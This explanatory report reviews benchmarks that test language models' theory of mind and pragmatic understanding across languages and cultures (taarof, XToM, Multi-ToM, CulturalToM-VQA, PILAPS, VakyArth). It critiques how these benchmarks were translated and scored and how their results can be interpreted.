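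The models' results fit the same explanation. DeepSeek V3's score nearly doubled when the language changed to Persian, more likely because Persian led it to apply the right customs than because it became better at reasoning about people. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) likewise attributes the low scores to training data that came mostly from other languages and reflected other expectations.

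A model can also give a suitable reply without understanding the other person. It only has to produce the next line, not state what the taxi driver wants or believes, and the rule "decline the first offer" is enough for many scenarios. In one restaurant scene, GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because it was customary for the man to pay, though the prompt hadn't said the model was playing a man. On 110 matched pairs of scenarios, it followed the custom 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, though the expected answer was the same for both.

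Real taarof requires people to infer what others are thinking. A host has to work out whether a guest who has refused twice is being polite or is really full. The scenarios where taarof is out of place come closest to testing this. In one, a cooking instructor who is unsure about a new recipe asks a student to taste her cake and comment on it. The student should realise that she needs an honest opinion and accept. But a reader who knows nothing about taarof would also accept, so a correct reply doesn't show that the reader understood what she wanted.

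An item could separate the two abilities by explaining the custom in the story and varying who knows it. Suppose Leila wants tea but refuses a first cup from her aunt in Tehran, and later refuses one from a Danish colleague who has never heard of taarof. The test question would be, "Which of them now believes that Leila doesn't want tea?" To answer it, the reader has to work out that the aunt will discount Leila's "no" and the colleague will believe it, which takes more than knowing that one should decline the first offer.

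## Two benchmarks translated from English, XToM and Multi-ToM

One model's score on taarof nearly doubled when researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, probably because Persian led it to apply Iranian customs. A false-belief story involves few customs, so the language it is written in should matter less. XToM tests this with the same questions in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Multi-ToM, an older benchmark, translates a wider mix of items and also tries to adapt them to each culture.

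### Turning three English tests into five languages

Chan and colleagues took 300 stories or dialogues from each of ToMi, FANToM and NegotiationToM, a set of dialogues in which two campers bargain over food, water and firewood. The 900 texts came with 3,023 questions, or 15,115 across the five languages.

GPT-4o produced a first translation, and three native speakers of each target language corrected it. Chan and colleagues also replaced the characters' names with "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on (preprint, June 2025). FANToM had taken its names from a list of common American ones, and a name alone can sway a model's answer.

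The native speakers then graded the translations by counting errors. Each error costs points according to its type and severity, and the formula divides the total by the length of the text:

Quality score = (1 − penalty points / number of words) × 100

A translation normally passes with a score of 90, but Chan and colleagues required 95. The corrected versions averaged between 98.4 and almost 100. Before correction, only one of GPT-4o's drafts, the German version of ToMi, averaged below 95.

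This is careful work by the standards of the field, but the formula penalizes mistakes less in longer texts. A mistake worth 5 penalty points lowers the score of a German ToMi story of average length (52 words) to 90.4, which fails, but lowers the score of a 652-word German FANToM conversation only to 99.2. Yet a single wrong word about who left the room can change the correct answer in either text.

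Mistakes also got through. The published Chinese instructions for the camping negotiations, for example, have "matches" where the English has "firewood". This may be harmless if the dialogues contain the same substitution. People may have missed it because campers might bargain over matches too. The project had only 12 native speakers for both correcting and grading, so some may have graded their own corrections.

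### Good scores on facts, worse ones on beliefs

The FANToM part of XToM has two main kinds of question. Fact questions ask about something that came up in the conversation, and belief questions ask what a character who missed part of it believes. Each belief question has two options, so guessing would get about 50% right. The table shows how three of the ten models scored when answering directly.

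| Correct answers (%) | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, facts | 93.3 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, beliefs | 75.5 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o, facts | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o, beliefs | 54.1 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, facts | 95.0 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, beliefs | 58.8 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 53.1 | 42.1 |

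All three models could follow the conversations in every language, but they did much worse on questions about beliefs. Only Llama 3.3 did best in English. GPT-4o did best in Japanese, scoring 11 points higher than in Chinese and 12.5 points higher than in German. DeepSeek R1 scored lowest in English, nearly 9 points below its Chinese score.

Each language has 318 of these belief questions, so a gap of less than about 8 points between two languages could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps probably aren't, but they depend on the prompt. When Chan and colleagues added "let's think step by step", DeepSeek R1's scores fell to between 65% and 67% in all five languages, and it was no longer weaker in English. GPT-4o improved in every language, and English became its best at 72.6%.

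They also depend on the task. When asked what the campers believed about each other's priorities, DeepSeek R1 scored 63% in English and between 52% and 57% in the other languages. The FANToM results therefore don't show that DeepSeek R1 reasons about minds better in Chinese than in English in general.

Training on one language could raise scores in another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 30.8% of the Chinese belief questions correctly before training and 48.7% after training on English items alone. Chan and colleagues treat such gains as a sign that the ability transfers between languages. But 48.7% is no better than guessing, so the training may only have stopped the model from favouring the wrong option, which in FANToM often gives a detailed account of what the character missed.

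### What the consistency figures can show

Chan and colleagues also checked how often a model gave the same answer to a question in all five languages. For fact questions, models with higher accuracy were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.89. For belief questions, accuracy and consistency were almost uncorrelated (-0.08). They conclude that models' reasoning about beliefs varies a great deal from one language to another.

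It may well vary, but the correlation is weak evidence of this. If consistency includes giving the same wrong answer every time, as their description suggests, a very inaccurate model can be just as consistent as a very accurate one. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of being right in each language, independently of the others. With two options, its chance of giving the same answer in all five is:

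P(same answer five times) = *p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵

| Accuracy | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all five languages | 59% | 17% | 6% | 17% | 59% |

As accuracy increases, consistency falls until accuracy reaches 50% and then rises. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be near zero even when accuracy fully determines consistency. The models' accuracy on belief questions fell on both sides of 50%, from about 10% for GPT-3.5 to 84% for DeepSeek R1. Their accuracy on fact questions was nearly always above 70%, where more accurate models are bound to be more consistent.

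Real answers aren't independent across languages, so the true figures would differ from those in the table. Comparing each model's consistency with what its accuracy alone would predict would be more informative.

### Nobody answered the questions in any language

Chan and colleagues report no human scores. The native speakers corrected and graded the translations, but no one took the test. Al Nazi and colleagues report that people scored 87.5% on the original English FANToM, but we can't infer from that score how difficult the Japanese version is.

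Some results from the ToMi part suggest that this matters. On simple questions like the one about the onion, DeepSeek R1 scored 85% in English, 62% in Chinese and 37% in Japanese. Yet on questions that ought to be harder, about what one character thinks another believes, it scored at least 96% in every language. In Chinese, GPT-4o and all three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, also did much worse on the simple questions than on the harder ones.

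A model that can work out what Person 1 thinks Person 2 believes can presumably work out what Person 2 believes, so the wording may be the problem. The English question is where Person 2 "will look for the onion", and the printed Chinese version is closer to "where will Person 2 go to look for the onion". A reader could read this as asking where Person 2 must go to find it, as some English-speaking 3-year-olds seem to have done with a similar question. The harder questions normally need a verb for "think", and some Chinese belief verbs give away part of the answer. Giving both kinds of question to a few dozen Chinese and Japanese speakers would show whether they have the same trouble.

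Without such scores, a drop from one language to another could come from the model, the translation or the answer key. Some comparisons between models are still informative. On FANToM's belief questions, Llama 3.3 beat GPT-4o by about 5 points in English but trailed it by 17 in Japanese. GPT-4o scored higher in Japanese than in English, whereas a harder Japanese version should have lowered both models' scores. So at least part of the reversal must come from how each model handles each language.

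Chan and colleagues suggested in their preprint that cultural mismatch was one cause, and gave a conversation about Thanksgiving and Christmas as an example. Person 5 arrives after the others have talked about discovering a talent for cooking. When asked what Person 5 believes about those discoveries, a model should answer that Person 5 is unaware of them. One model did so in English, German and French but not in Chinese or Japanese.

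Culture is an unlikely explanation, because the answer depends on when Person 5 arrived, and a reader can work that out without having heard of Thanksgiving. The model also got the German and French versions right, though Germans and French people don't celebrate the American holiday either. In the final paper, Chan and colleagues keep the example but put more weight on differences in how much training text each language has.

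The gaps may also be shrinking. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the 22 tested for *CogToM*, including newer ones, averaged nearly the same in Chinese as in English. Most of the more recent models did slightly better in Chinese. But English and Chinese are among the languages with the most text to learn from, so these results don't show how models do in Bangla or Persian. Many researchers still don't check for gaps between languages. *Jev-ToM* (2026) cites XToM as a reason to consider language when testing models, but its own comparison is only in English.

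### Equal meaning or local situations

An XToM item must mean the same thing in every language. If the French story had an extra character, or the Japanese one a different hiding place, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the language or the story. The rule is only a minor limitation in a false-belief task, because a story about someone who doesn't see an onion being moved could take place anywhere.

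The rule would be much more limiting in a test of manners. Suppose a researcher wants an item about the Iranian taxi driver who says "Be my guest this time" and expects to be paid. If she translates the words into English and removes Iran from the story, most readers will think the driver is being generous, and the Persian answer key will be wrong for the English version. She could replace the remark with one that English speakers don't take literally, such as "We must have lunch sometime". The two items would then test similar skills, but with different stories, and one might be easier. If she requires both the same meaning and the same answer, she has to drop the item.

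XToM avoids the problem because none of its sources is a test of tact, so it has no white-lie or faux pas items. Chan and colleagues list the missing faux pas test as a limitation. They also acknowledge that their languages range only from Western Europe to East Asia, because qualified native speakers of other languages were hard to find.

The graders compare each translation with the English, so better proofreading wouldn't bring such situations back. Their checklist includes whether a text suits its audience, but it also lists additions and omissions as errors, so a translator who reworked a scene to fit local manners could lose points.

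The camping negotiations come closest to testing manners, because their questions are about what a speaker is trying to do with a remark. One possible answer is that the speaker is saying they don't need an item. In English, that answer would normally fit a camper who says, "I can manage without the extra water." But where people first turn things down out of politeness, the camper may want the water and expect the other camper to offer it again.

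XToM uses the answers from the English dialogues for every language. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 scored between 45 and 49 out of 100 on these questions in all five languages, so they matched the English answers about equally well in each, but the scores don't measure whether a Japanese reader would choose those answers.

### New names and festivals in Multi-ToM

Sadhu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-ToM*, tried to combine a shared set of items with some local culture. They chose 502 of ToMBench's questions, including some on faux pas, hints and white lies, and translated them into Arabic, Bangla, Chinese, French, Hindi and Russian. ToMBench was originally in Chinese, so the Chinese items were apparently translated into English and back.

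GPT-4 translated each item, and GPT-3.5 checked the translation and revised it where necessary. The researchers then translated many of the items back into English with Google Translate to check whether the story had changed. This can reveal a missing sentence, but not a change in how people interpret a remark. "Be my guest this time" could be translated into Persian and back word for word even if Persian readers would interpret it differently.

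For a second version, Sadhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 adapt each story to a culture by changing names, settings and other details. The models had to keep the plot and the point of each answer, and were told, "Do not get creative with the question and answers." They rewrote the stories in English before translation, and the researchers found the results better and easier to check that way.

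The researchers tested six models and found that their average scores changed little. The two strongest, however, often did worse. Adding up the published results gives these overall scores before and after the cultural changes:

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| English | 79.1% → 71.7% | 79.5% → 71.7% |
| Chinese | 79.7% → 73.3% | 80.3% → 75.5% |
| Russian | 75.7% → 70.3% | 75.5% → 73.9% |
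| Arabic | 72.1% → 65.1% | 75.5% → 69.1% |
| French | 72.5% → 72.5% | 72.1% → 75.7% |
| Hindi | 71.5% → 71.7% | 73.7% → 74.7% |
| Bangla | 67.3% → 66.7% | 71.1% → 72.3% |

The comparison is cleanest in English, because the first English version needed no translation. In the other languages, the first version was already partly adapted, since the researchers had told GPT-4 to adjust place names, festivals, toys and idioms as it translated. In English, both models did worse on all eight types of task after the changes. On faux pas questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 76.3% to 64.9% and Claude's from 78.4% to 68.0%.

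Sadhu and colleagues think the added names, places and details distracted the models. The rewriting may also have damaged the items. Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5, which did the rewriting, were weaker than the best models tested, and either could have blurred a clue or changed what a character knew. The researchers checked that the plots were intact but didn't have people answer either version, so we can't tell whether the items became harder for people too. The faux pas questions also come from only 25 stories, so a few damaged stories could account for most of the fall.

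In French, the cultural changes seemed to raise faux pas scores by 8 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Claude, but the first French version may have been faulty. In that version, Claude scored 39% on a set of ambiguous stories, compared with at least 67% in every other language. These French stories averaged 82 words or word fragments by the researchers' count, compared with 152 in English, so part of the text had probably gone missing. After the cultural changes, the French stories averaged 163, and Claude's score rose to 75%.

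### Why new details leave the convention alone

These cultural changes are surface adaptation, which replaces names, places and objects but keeps the plot and the answer. A child may fail a false-belief task only because they have never seen a box of plasters, so using a familiar box would make the test fairer.

The method does little to adapt an item about manners to another culture. Suppose a model moves the story of the new curtains to Dhaka and renames Jill and Lisa as Farida and Nusrat. Nusrat still says the curtains are horrible, and the answer key still counts this as something she shouldn't have said. If people in Dhaka have a different view of how frank friends may be, changing the names won't make the answer key reflect it.

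Surface adaptation can even cause a good answer to be scored as wrong. In an English item, for example, a guest might turn down a cup of coffee, with "she doesn't want one" as the correct answer. Following its instructions, a model moves the scene to Tehran, changes the coffee to tea and keeps the answer. A reader who knows about taarof now has good reason to think the guest may want tea, but that answer is wrong under the original key.

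This could explain some of the lower scores in Multi-ToM, though there is no direct evidence for it. To check, researchers would need to go through the items that models got wrong only after the changes and ask people from each community how they would answer them. *PILAPS* (2026) uses a more ambitious kind of adaptation, which aims to preserve what a remark does in a conversation even if the words have to change.

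### Pictures from many cultures, questions in English

Al Nazi and colleagues built CulturalToM-VQA (December 2025) from local scenes instead of adapting English stories. It has 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 pictures of rituals, meals, family occasions and other social scenes. People chose the pictures, and GPT-4.1 described them and wrote the questions. Two reviewers with a background in cultural studies, who had spent 40 hours preparing, then checked the questions. About 2,000 of the original 7,092 questions failed either an automatic check or this review.

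The researchers tested ten small open models that can process images. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 93.9% right. On a sample of 481 questions, the majority answer of three people was correct 98.3% of the time. The models did worst on false-belief questions, with scores from 19% to 83%.

The high scores are weak evidence that models understand the pictures, because Qwen2.5-VL did almost as well without them. It scored between 90% and 95% from the text alone, at most 2.5 points less than with the images. In one question, the model has to choose whether a group of children share a feeling of disappointment, nervousness, confusion or happiness. Three Qwen models correctly chose happiness without seeing the children, but a person given only the text said that the question couldn't be answered.

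Al Nazi and colleagues trace this to their own efforts to avoid stereotypes. The reviewers removed material that made people look undignified, so the correct answers tended to describe people as happy, capable or at ease. The wrong answers were often negative. A model that tended to choose the most pleasant description could score very well without knowing anything about the culture in the picture.

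The benchmark also doesn't test whether language matters, because all its questions are in English. One of its three sources of pictures came with questions that local people had written in their own languages, which GPT-4.1 could use as background. For the harder benchmark questions, GPT-4.1 could also move a scene to a comparable but less familiar culture, but had to "keep the mental-state logic consistent". Multi-ToM does something similar with stories, and both carry the risk that a custom in the new setting changes the right answer.

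The comparisons between countries use only the 83 pictures from that one source, so each country has a handful at most. A few awkward pictures could explain one model's scores of 70% to 75% for Argentina and Russia.

The human score has a similar weakness. Three people agreed with nearly all the answers, but the researchers don't say where those people came from. Their agreement suggests that the questions are clear, though it doesn't show that people in Nigeria or Romania would interpret pictures of their own customs in the same way.

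## PILAPS, a test of deceit and indirect speech in English and Chinese

PILAPS, which Jiani Cao, Anna Korhonen and Chen Cecilia Liu of the University of Cambridge released in November 2026, allows the wording to differ between English and Chinese as long as the remark serves the same purpose in the conversation. If an English speaker answers no with an idiom, for example, the Chinese speaker can answer no with a different one. XToM's translators had to keep the meaning of every sentence fixed.

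The benchmark has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, from three kinds of source.

| Part | English source | Chinese source | Items per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short written stories | PragMega, a set of tests by psychologists | Adapted from the English | 165 |
| A question and an indirect reply | LUDWIG, a collection of short exchanges | Adapted from the English | 718 |
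| Television dialogue | *The Big Bang Theory* | *My Own Swordsman*, a 2006 comedy | 60 |

The written stories cover coherence, deceit, humour, indirect speech, irony, metaphor and breaches of Grice's maxims. The short exchanges cover an eighth phenomenon, implicature, and the task is to decide whether a reply means yes or no. The television dialogue covers only humour, irony and breaches of the maxims.

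Three quarters of the items are therefore yes-or-no questions, and each language has only 20 items on deceit and 20 on indirect speech. The overall scores weight eleven tasks equally, so one deceit item affects them as much as 36 yes-or-no questions do.

### Changing the words to keep the purpose

Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) drafted a Chinese version of each written story. They were told to replace English names with Chinese ones and to adapt culturally specific expressions so that the text read naturally. For metaphors, they first had to identify the underlying comparison.

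Annotators then scored each draft out of five for fluency, adequacy (whether it kept the information and the speaker's intention) and compliance (whether it still worked as the same multiple-choice item). They revised the highest-scoring draft and checked it against the English. For the short exchanges, GPT-4o produced the only draft and annotators corrected it.

In one exchange, one person asks, "Are you a morning person?" and the other replies, "I'm more of a night owl." The Chinese reply uses *yemaozi*, literally "night cat", an everyday word for someone who stays up late. If the translator had kept the owl, a Chinese reader might have failed the item because the idiom was unfamiliar. With *yemaozi*, the reader has to infer, as an English reader does, that the answer is no.

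A second annotator rescored 52 drafts, and 97.4% of the new scores were within one point of the originals. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale, especially if most of the drafts were good.

The compliance score is a bigger concern for items about manners. To score well, a draft had to preserve the relationship between the remark and every answer option, so an option that was wrong in English had to stay wrong in Chinese. This keeps the two versions comparable, but as in XToM, the English answers determine which answers count as correct in the other language.

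### Five jokes that had to go

The researchers dropped five of PragMega's 25 jokes because those jokes depended on puns that wouldn't work in Chinese. A pun needs a phrase with two meanings, and the nearest phrase in another language often has only one.

In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) describe the same problem with a joke from this set. A famous French mime has died, and the doctor says, "He went quietly." The Slovene word for "quietly" means only "without noise", so their team found a Slovene phrase with two meanings, *brez cirkusa*, "without a circus", which also means "without a fuss". They wrote a new story around it, in which a circus dismisses two clowns on suspicion of theft and a journalist asks whether they went peacefully.

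The Slovene version kept all 25 jokes this way. In *Pragmatics understanding benchmark for Czech, Slovenian and Croatian PragMega CzeSloCro*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) report that they also rewrote or replaced some items completely for the Czech and Croatian versions.

Dropping the puns keeps the scores comparable, because a replacement joke, like a replacement for the Iranian taxi driver's offer, may be easier or harder than the original. But dropping them also leaves only the jokes that work in both languages.

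Rewriting an item can also change the correct answer. In one English item, a mother says of her son's girlfriend, "This young lady is 100% polyester", and the correct answer is that the girl's behaviour wasn't very natural. In the Slovene version, the mother says that the girl is playing blind man's buff, and the correct answer is that she wasn't very sincere. Both remarks criticise the girl indirectly, but the Slovene mother judges her more harshly.

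### What the deceit items ask

PILAPS defines deceit as misleading someone to achieve a hidden goal. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, which used the same set of English stories, calls the lies in them white lies. The published examples fit PILAPS's definition better, because the boys in them lie to protect themselves rather than anyone's feelings. Dan breaks his mother's vase and blames the dog. Henry turns off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother he has been reading. Peter says he has a terrible stomach-ache when he hears that there will be boiled sprouts for dinner.

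Each item asks why the character answered as he did. In PILAPS, one type of wrong answer is that the remark is a conventional politeness formula. In Chinese, that could sometimes be the better answer, for example when a guest says she has already eaten.

The appendix includes Peter's item, which has four options. The correct answer is that he wants to avoid eating the sprouts, and the literal one is that his stomach hurts. The other two are that he doesn't want to get into trouble for eating sprouts and that he wants sprouts every night. Neither is labelled as the politeness option, and neither describes a politeness formula. In Henry's item, the option labelled "social convention" is that he wants his mother to believe he has been watching television, which is the opposite of what he wants.

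Chinese readers would almost certainly agree that these options are wrong. Both Chinese and English readers might hesitate longer over the literal option in Peter's item, because nothing in the story rules out a real stomach-ache.

Other deceit items could be riskier. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* gives "I love the gift" as an example of a polite deceit. A Chinese reader could see such a remark, like Helen's thanks for her encyclopedias, as customary rather than deceitful.

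The researchers didn't check this with Chinese readers. In earlier work, 374 people had answered the English stories, but the native speakers recruited for PILAPS answered only the television items, none of which is about deceit or indirect speech.

The psychologists behind PragMega had found a reason to expect cultural differences. In *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, Sammy Floyd, Olessia Jouravlev and colleagues report giving 776 people an eight-hour set of tests. The scores fell into three groups, one dependent on social conventions, one on intonation and one on knowledge of how the world works. If knowing the conventions is partly a separate skill, a reader who grew up with different ones could reason well and still do badly on those items. In MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, Jouravlev suggests that Russian speakers, who tend to be more direct,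 may process indirect requests differently from English speakers.

### Who chose the wrong options

The models' errors are some indirect evidence about the answer key. Eight models each answered the 20 deceit items under three wordings of the instructions, giving 480 answers in each language.

| Deceit items | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 400 | 356 |
| Took the remark literally | 61 | 76 |
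| Chose a wrong non-literal motive | 19 | 48 |

The models made 44 more errors in Chinese than in English, and in 29 of these they chose a wrong non-literal motive, a category that includes the politeness options. We would expect this if the politeness options made more sense to Chinese readers.

But the four Chinese models made slightly fewer errors in Chinese (42) than in English (48). Nearly all the extra errors came from three Llama models, which went from 32 errors in English to 79 in Chinese. If the rejected motives were good answers in Chinese, models trained on a lot of Chinese text should also have chosen them more often in Chinese. It seems more likely that the Llama models followed the Chinese stories less well and guessed more often. Two of the three wrong options are non-literal, so guessing would add more non-literal errors than literal ones. However, the Chinese models' answers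 are weak evidence of how Chinese readers would answer.

### The gap that English scores hid

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English and then in Chinese, when the models answered directly.

| Model | Deceit | Indirect speech | All eleven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3 → 95.0 | 93.3 → 98.3 | 81.2 → 86.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 → 90.0 | 80.0 → 90.0 | 71.2 → 75.3 |
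| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 70.0 | 85.0 → 90.0 | 59.0 → 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.7 → 75.0 | 80.0 → 73.3 | 58.4 → 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0 → 95.0 | 96.7 → 100.0 | 93.5 → 92.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0 → 66.7 | 95.0 → 83.3 | 66.8 → 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3 → 61.7 | 75.0 → 75.0 | 53.0 → 41.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.3 → 40.0 | 88.3 → 36.7 | 51.1 → 36.3 |
| Average | 83.3 → 74.2 | 86.7 → 80.8 | 66.8 → 63.5 |

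The somewhat lower average scores in Chinese are a misleading measure of how hard the language is for models. On indirect speech, the smallest Llama model scored 52 points lower in Chinese than in English, while the other seven models together scored slightly higher.

Models that score the same in English can score very differently in Chinese. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B both got 90% on deceit in English, so a company choosing between them for Chinese customers would have had no reason to prefer either based on those scores. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B still got 90%, but Llama-3.3-70B got 67%. Across all the tasks, the difference between them grew from about 4 points in English to 21 in Chinese.

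Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, scored almost the same in English and Chinese. A large gap between the two languages is therefore a weakness of particular models, which developers can evidently avoid.

The researchers also disabled or minimised the built-in reasoning of the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models so it wouldn't interfere with their comparison of prompts. These models might well do better in normal use.

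### Where a model comes from

The researchers grouped the models by the main language of the setting where their developers built them. The two groups had similar scores in English, with 67.4% for the four Chinese-origin models and 66.1% for the four English-origin models. In Chinese, the Chinese-origin models rose to 70.7%, while the English-origin models fell to 56.3%.

Three of the four English-origin models are Llamas, though, and the fourth is Gemini. Without Gemini, the English-origin average falls from 57.0% to 44.2%. The researchers repeated the analysis eight times, leaving out a different model each time, and always found the same pattern, but every run still included at least two Llamas. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its family, and they treat the result as descriptive rather than causal.

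They suggest that training data explains this. Only about 8% of the text used to train the Llama 3 models was multilingual, whereas DeepSeek's developers emphasised Chinese. Four small models from other non-Chinese companies also did worse in Chinese, by 2 to 7 points. This suggests that the pattern isn't unique to Llama, although Llama's drop was larger.

But training on the local language doesn't guarantee a good score. Brglez and Vintar tested GaMS, a model with extra training on Slovene, on a larger Slovene test of implied meaning. It got 65%, while Google's Gemma 3, a general model of the same size, got 75%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GaMS was built on an older Gemma model and its developers consider it undertrained. GPT-5 got 81% on the same test, close to the Slovene speakers' average of about 85%, so strong models can evidently do well even in a language with about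 two million speakers.

GPT-5 also got 99% on the Slovene version of PragMega, but Brglez and Vintar suggest that models may have seen the original items in training, or may be relying on how closely the adapted items resemble them. The same concern applies to Gemini's near-perfect scores on the adapted Chinese stories. Brglez and Vintar recommend writing future tests from local material.

### Native speakers and the television items

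The television items offer a partial check because the researchers took them from separate English and Chinese series. Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, answered the 60 items in their own language.

| Correct answers (%) | Humour | Irony | Maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| English: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 |
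| English: average of eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| Chinese: native speakers | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Chinese: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Chinese: average of eight models | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Every model did worse on these items than on the written stories about the same phenomena. Most also did worse than the native speakers, but Gemini beat them on everything except the Chinese maxims.

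That doesn't show that Gemini has a better sense of humour. Only the script's ending to a joke counts as correct, and people got a third of the jokes wrong. In one scene, a man whose girlfriend has left him asks what the bright side is, and his friend replies, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." The line is funnier to a viewer who knows how much these characters love comics, but the item doesn't say who they are. The scripts may also have been in Gemini's training data. The researchers changed the names and condensed the scenes to make them harder to recognise, but kept the wording of the dialogue.

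The human scores are a rough guide at best. Ten people is a small sample, and Chinese speakers at Cambridge use English every day, so they may not interpret a remark as people in Chengdu would. Each language has only one series, and the items differ, so we can't tell whether a difference between the English and Chinese scores comes from the language or the series.

### Taking people at their word

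When models got an item wrong, they most often chose the literal option. Literal answers made up 79% of their errors in English and 66% in Chinese on the written stories, and 52% and 47% on the television items. Most items have only one literal option among three or four wrong ones, so random errors would be literal much less often.

People made literal errors less often than the models did. The largest difference was on Chinese irony, where literal answers made up 76% of the models' errors but 15% of the native speakers'. But the native speakers made only 20 errors on these items, so 15% is three answers.

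The researchers also asked a model what the speaker thought, felt or wanted, then added its reply to the prompt for the actual question. This raised average scores on the television items from 49.6% to 52.9% in English and from 47.9% to 53.8% in Chinese. It also reduced the share of errors that were literal answers, while general instructions to reason step by step slightly increased that share.

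Thinking about the speaker didn't help every model or close the gap between languages. Llama-3.3-70B improved to 70.6% in English and 60.8% in Chinese, still a gap of nearly 10 points. Gemini got slightly worse in both languages. Some models also switched from the literal option to another wrong one.

The wording that worked best asked what the speaker thought or wanted "beyond the literal meaning". But this may have given away part of the answer, because any literal option in PILAPS is wrong. A model could raise its score by always ruling that option out, without understanding the speaker any better.

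In a fifth of the items in the larger Slovene test, the speaker means exactly what they say. PILAPS would need similar items to distinguish a model that understands polite refusals from one that always assumes a guest who says she is full is just being polite.

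## VakyArth, a test written from scratch in four Indian languages

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), released in September, uses items that native speakers wrote from scratch in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, whereas PILAPS leaves out remarks that have no Chinese counterpart. In one Tamil item, a mother invites departing guests to stay and eat by saying "kai nenachittu po", literally "wet your hands and go". An author who started from an English story would be unlikely to write that line.

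### One author per language, three formats

The benchmark has 578 items, with 185 in Hindi, 125 in Punjabi and 134 each in Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, one native speaker with graduate training in language technology wrote all the items. The whole team then checked each item for ambiguity and errors, and removed items that a reader could solve from surface cues. Most items mix in some English, as people do in conversation, though the Tamil and Malayalam ones do so less. All are in Latin letters, because people often type these languages that way.

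The items cover implicature, speech acts, social pragmatics, deixis and coherence. Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as refusing or offering. Social pragmatics includes kinship terms, rank and ritual politeness. Deixis concerns words whose meaning depends on who is speaking and when, like the Hindi *kal*, which can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow". Coherence items require choosing the sentence that best continues a paragraph.

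Each area appears in three formats:

- **Multiple choice:** the model picks one of four interpretations, and the wrong ones include the literal meaning.
- **Inference:** the model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a Punjabi father tells his son he has told him 100 times not to play ball indoors. The statement is that he has said so 99 times before, and the correct answer is "contradiction", because the father is exaggerating.
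- **Translation:** the model translates a remark into English and should preserve what the speaker meant by it.

### A soft no, a protest and a modest host

In a Hindi example, a woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try"). The models predicted that she meant to come, though she promised only to try. Native speakers hear a polite no, according to Singh and colleagues. To infer that she doesn't intend to go, a reader has to know that people use this hedge to decline. English speakers say "I'll try" both when they mean it and when they are declining, and Hindi speakers presumably do too, so without further clues she is probably, but not certainly, declining.

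The Malayalam example is set at a wedding, where a young relative accepts a gift of cash and says "ithonnum vendaayirunnu" ("this wasn't necessary"). The reader has to infer whether the relative wants to turn the money down, and the models took the words as a real rejection. The convention is to protest while taking the money, much as Iranians first decline things they want. But the relative has already taken the cash, so even a reader who didn't know the convention could work out that the protest wasn't serious. English speakers similarly say "you shouldn't have", so this item would probably still work in translation.

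A Punjabi host who serves guests food and says "kuch khaas nahi baneya" ("nothing special was made") is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues give this as an example of a ritual offer but don't report how the models interpreted it. Someone who took the words literally would conclude that the host thinks poorly of the meal, while someone who knows that hosts play down their food can infer that the host wants the guests to eat and feel welcome. The convention doesn't reveal the host's opinion of the food, though, because a host might say the same thing after cooking for two days or after reheating some lentils. An item could fairly ask what the host wants the guests to do, but not whether the host thinks the meal is good.

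Singh and colleagues attribute such remarks to a South Asian preference for indirectness, but the evidence on requests in Hindi is mixed. Kumari and Reddy (*(In)directness of Requesting in Hindi*, 2012) surveyed about 160 native speakers at a university in Delhi. Of the answers to a question about how they would get a stranger to move up in a queue, 69% were direct commands. Speakers made these polite with honorifics, such as the respectful verb form *dijiye* ("give") instead of the plain *do*. They used fewer commands when asking friends or relatives for money, which is a bigger favour. The survey didn't cover refusals, but it suggests that a Hindi speaker can be direct and polite at once.

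### Good at choosing, poor at inference

The team tested Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, Cohere's Command A 111B and Sarvam 105B, which its developers trained specifically on Indian languages. All five are open-weight models, which means that developers can download and run them. Leading commercial models would probably do better. Averaging the published results across the five models gives these scores, with translation rated by COMET, an automatic measure on which higher is better:

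| | Multiple choice | Inference | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 88% | 55% | 0.77 |
| Punjabi | 63% | 32% | 0.72 |
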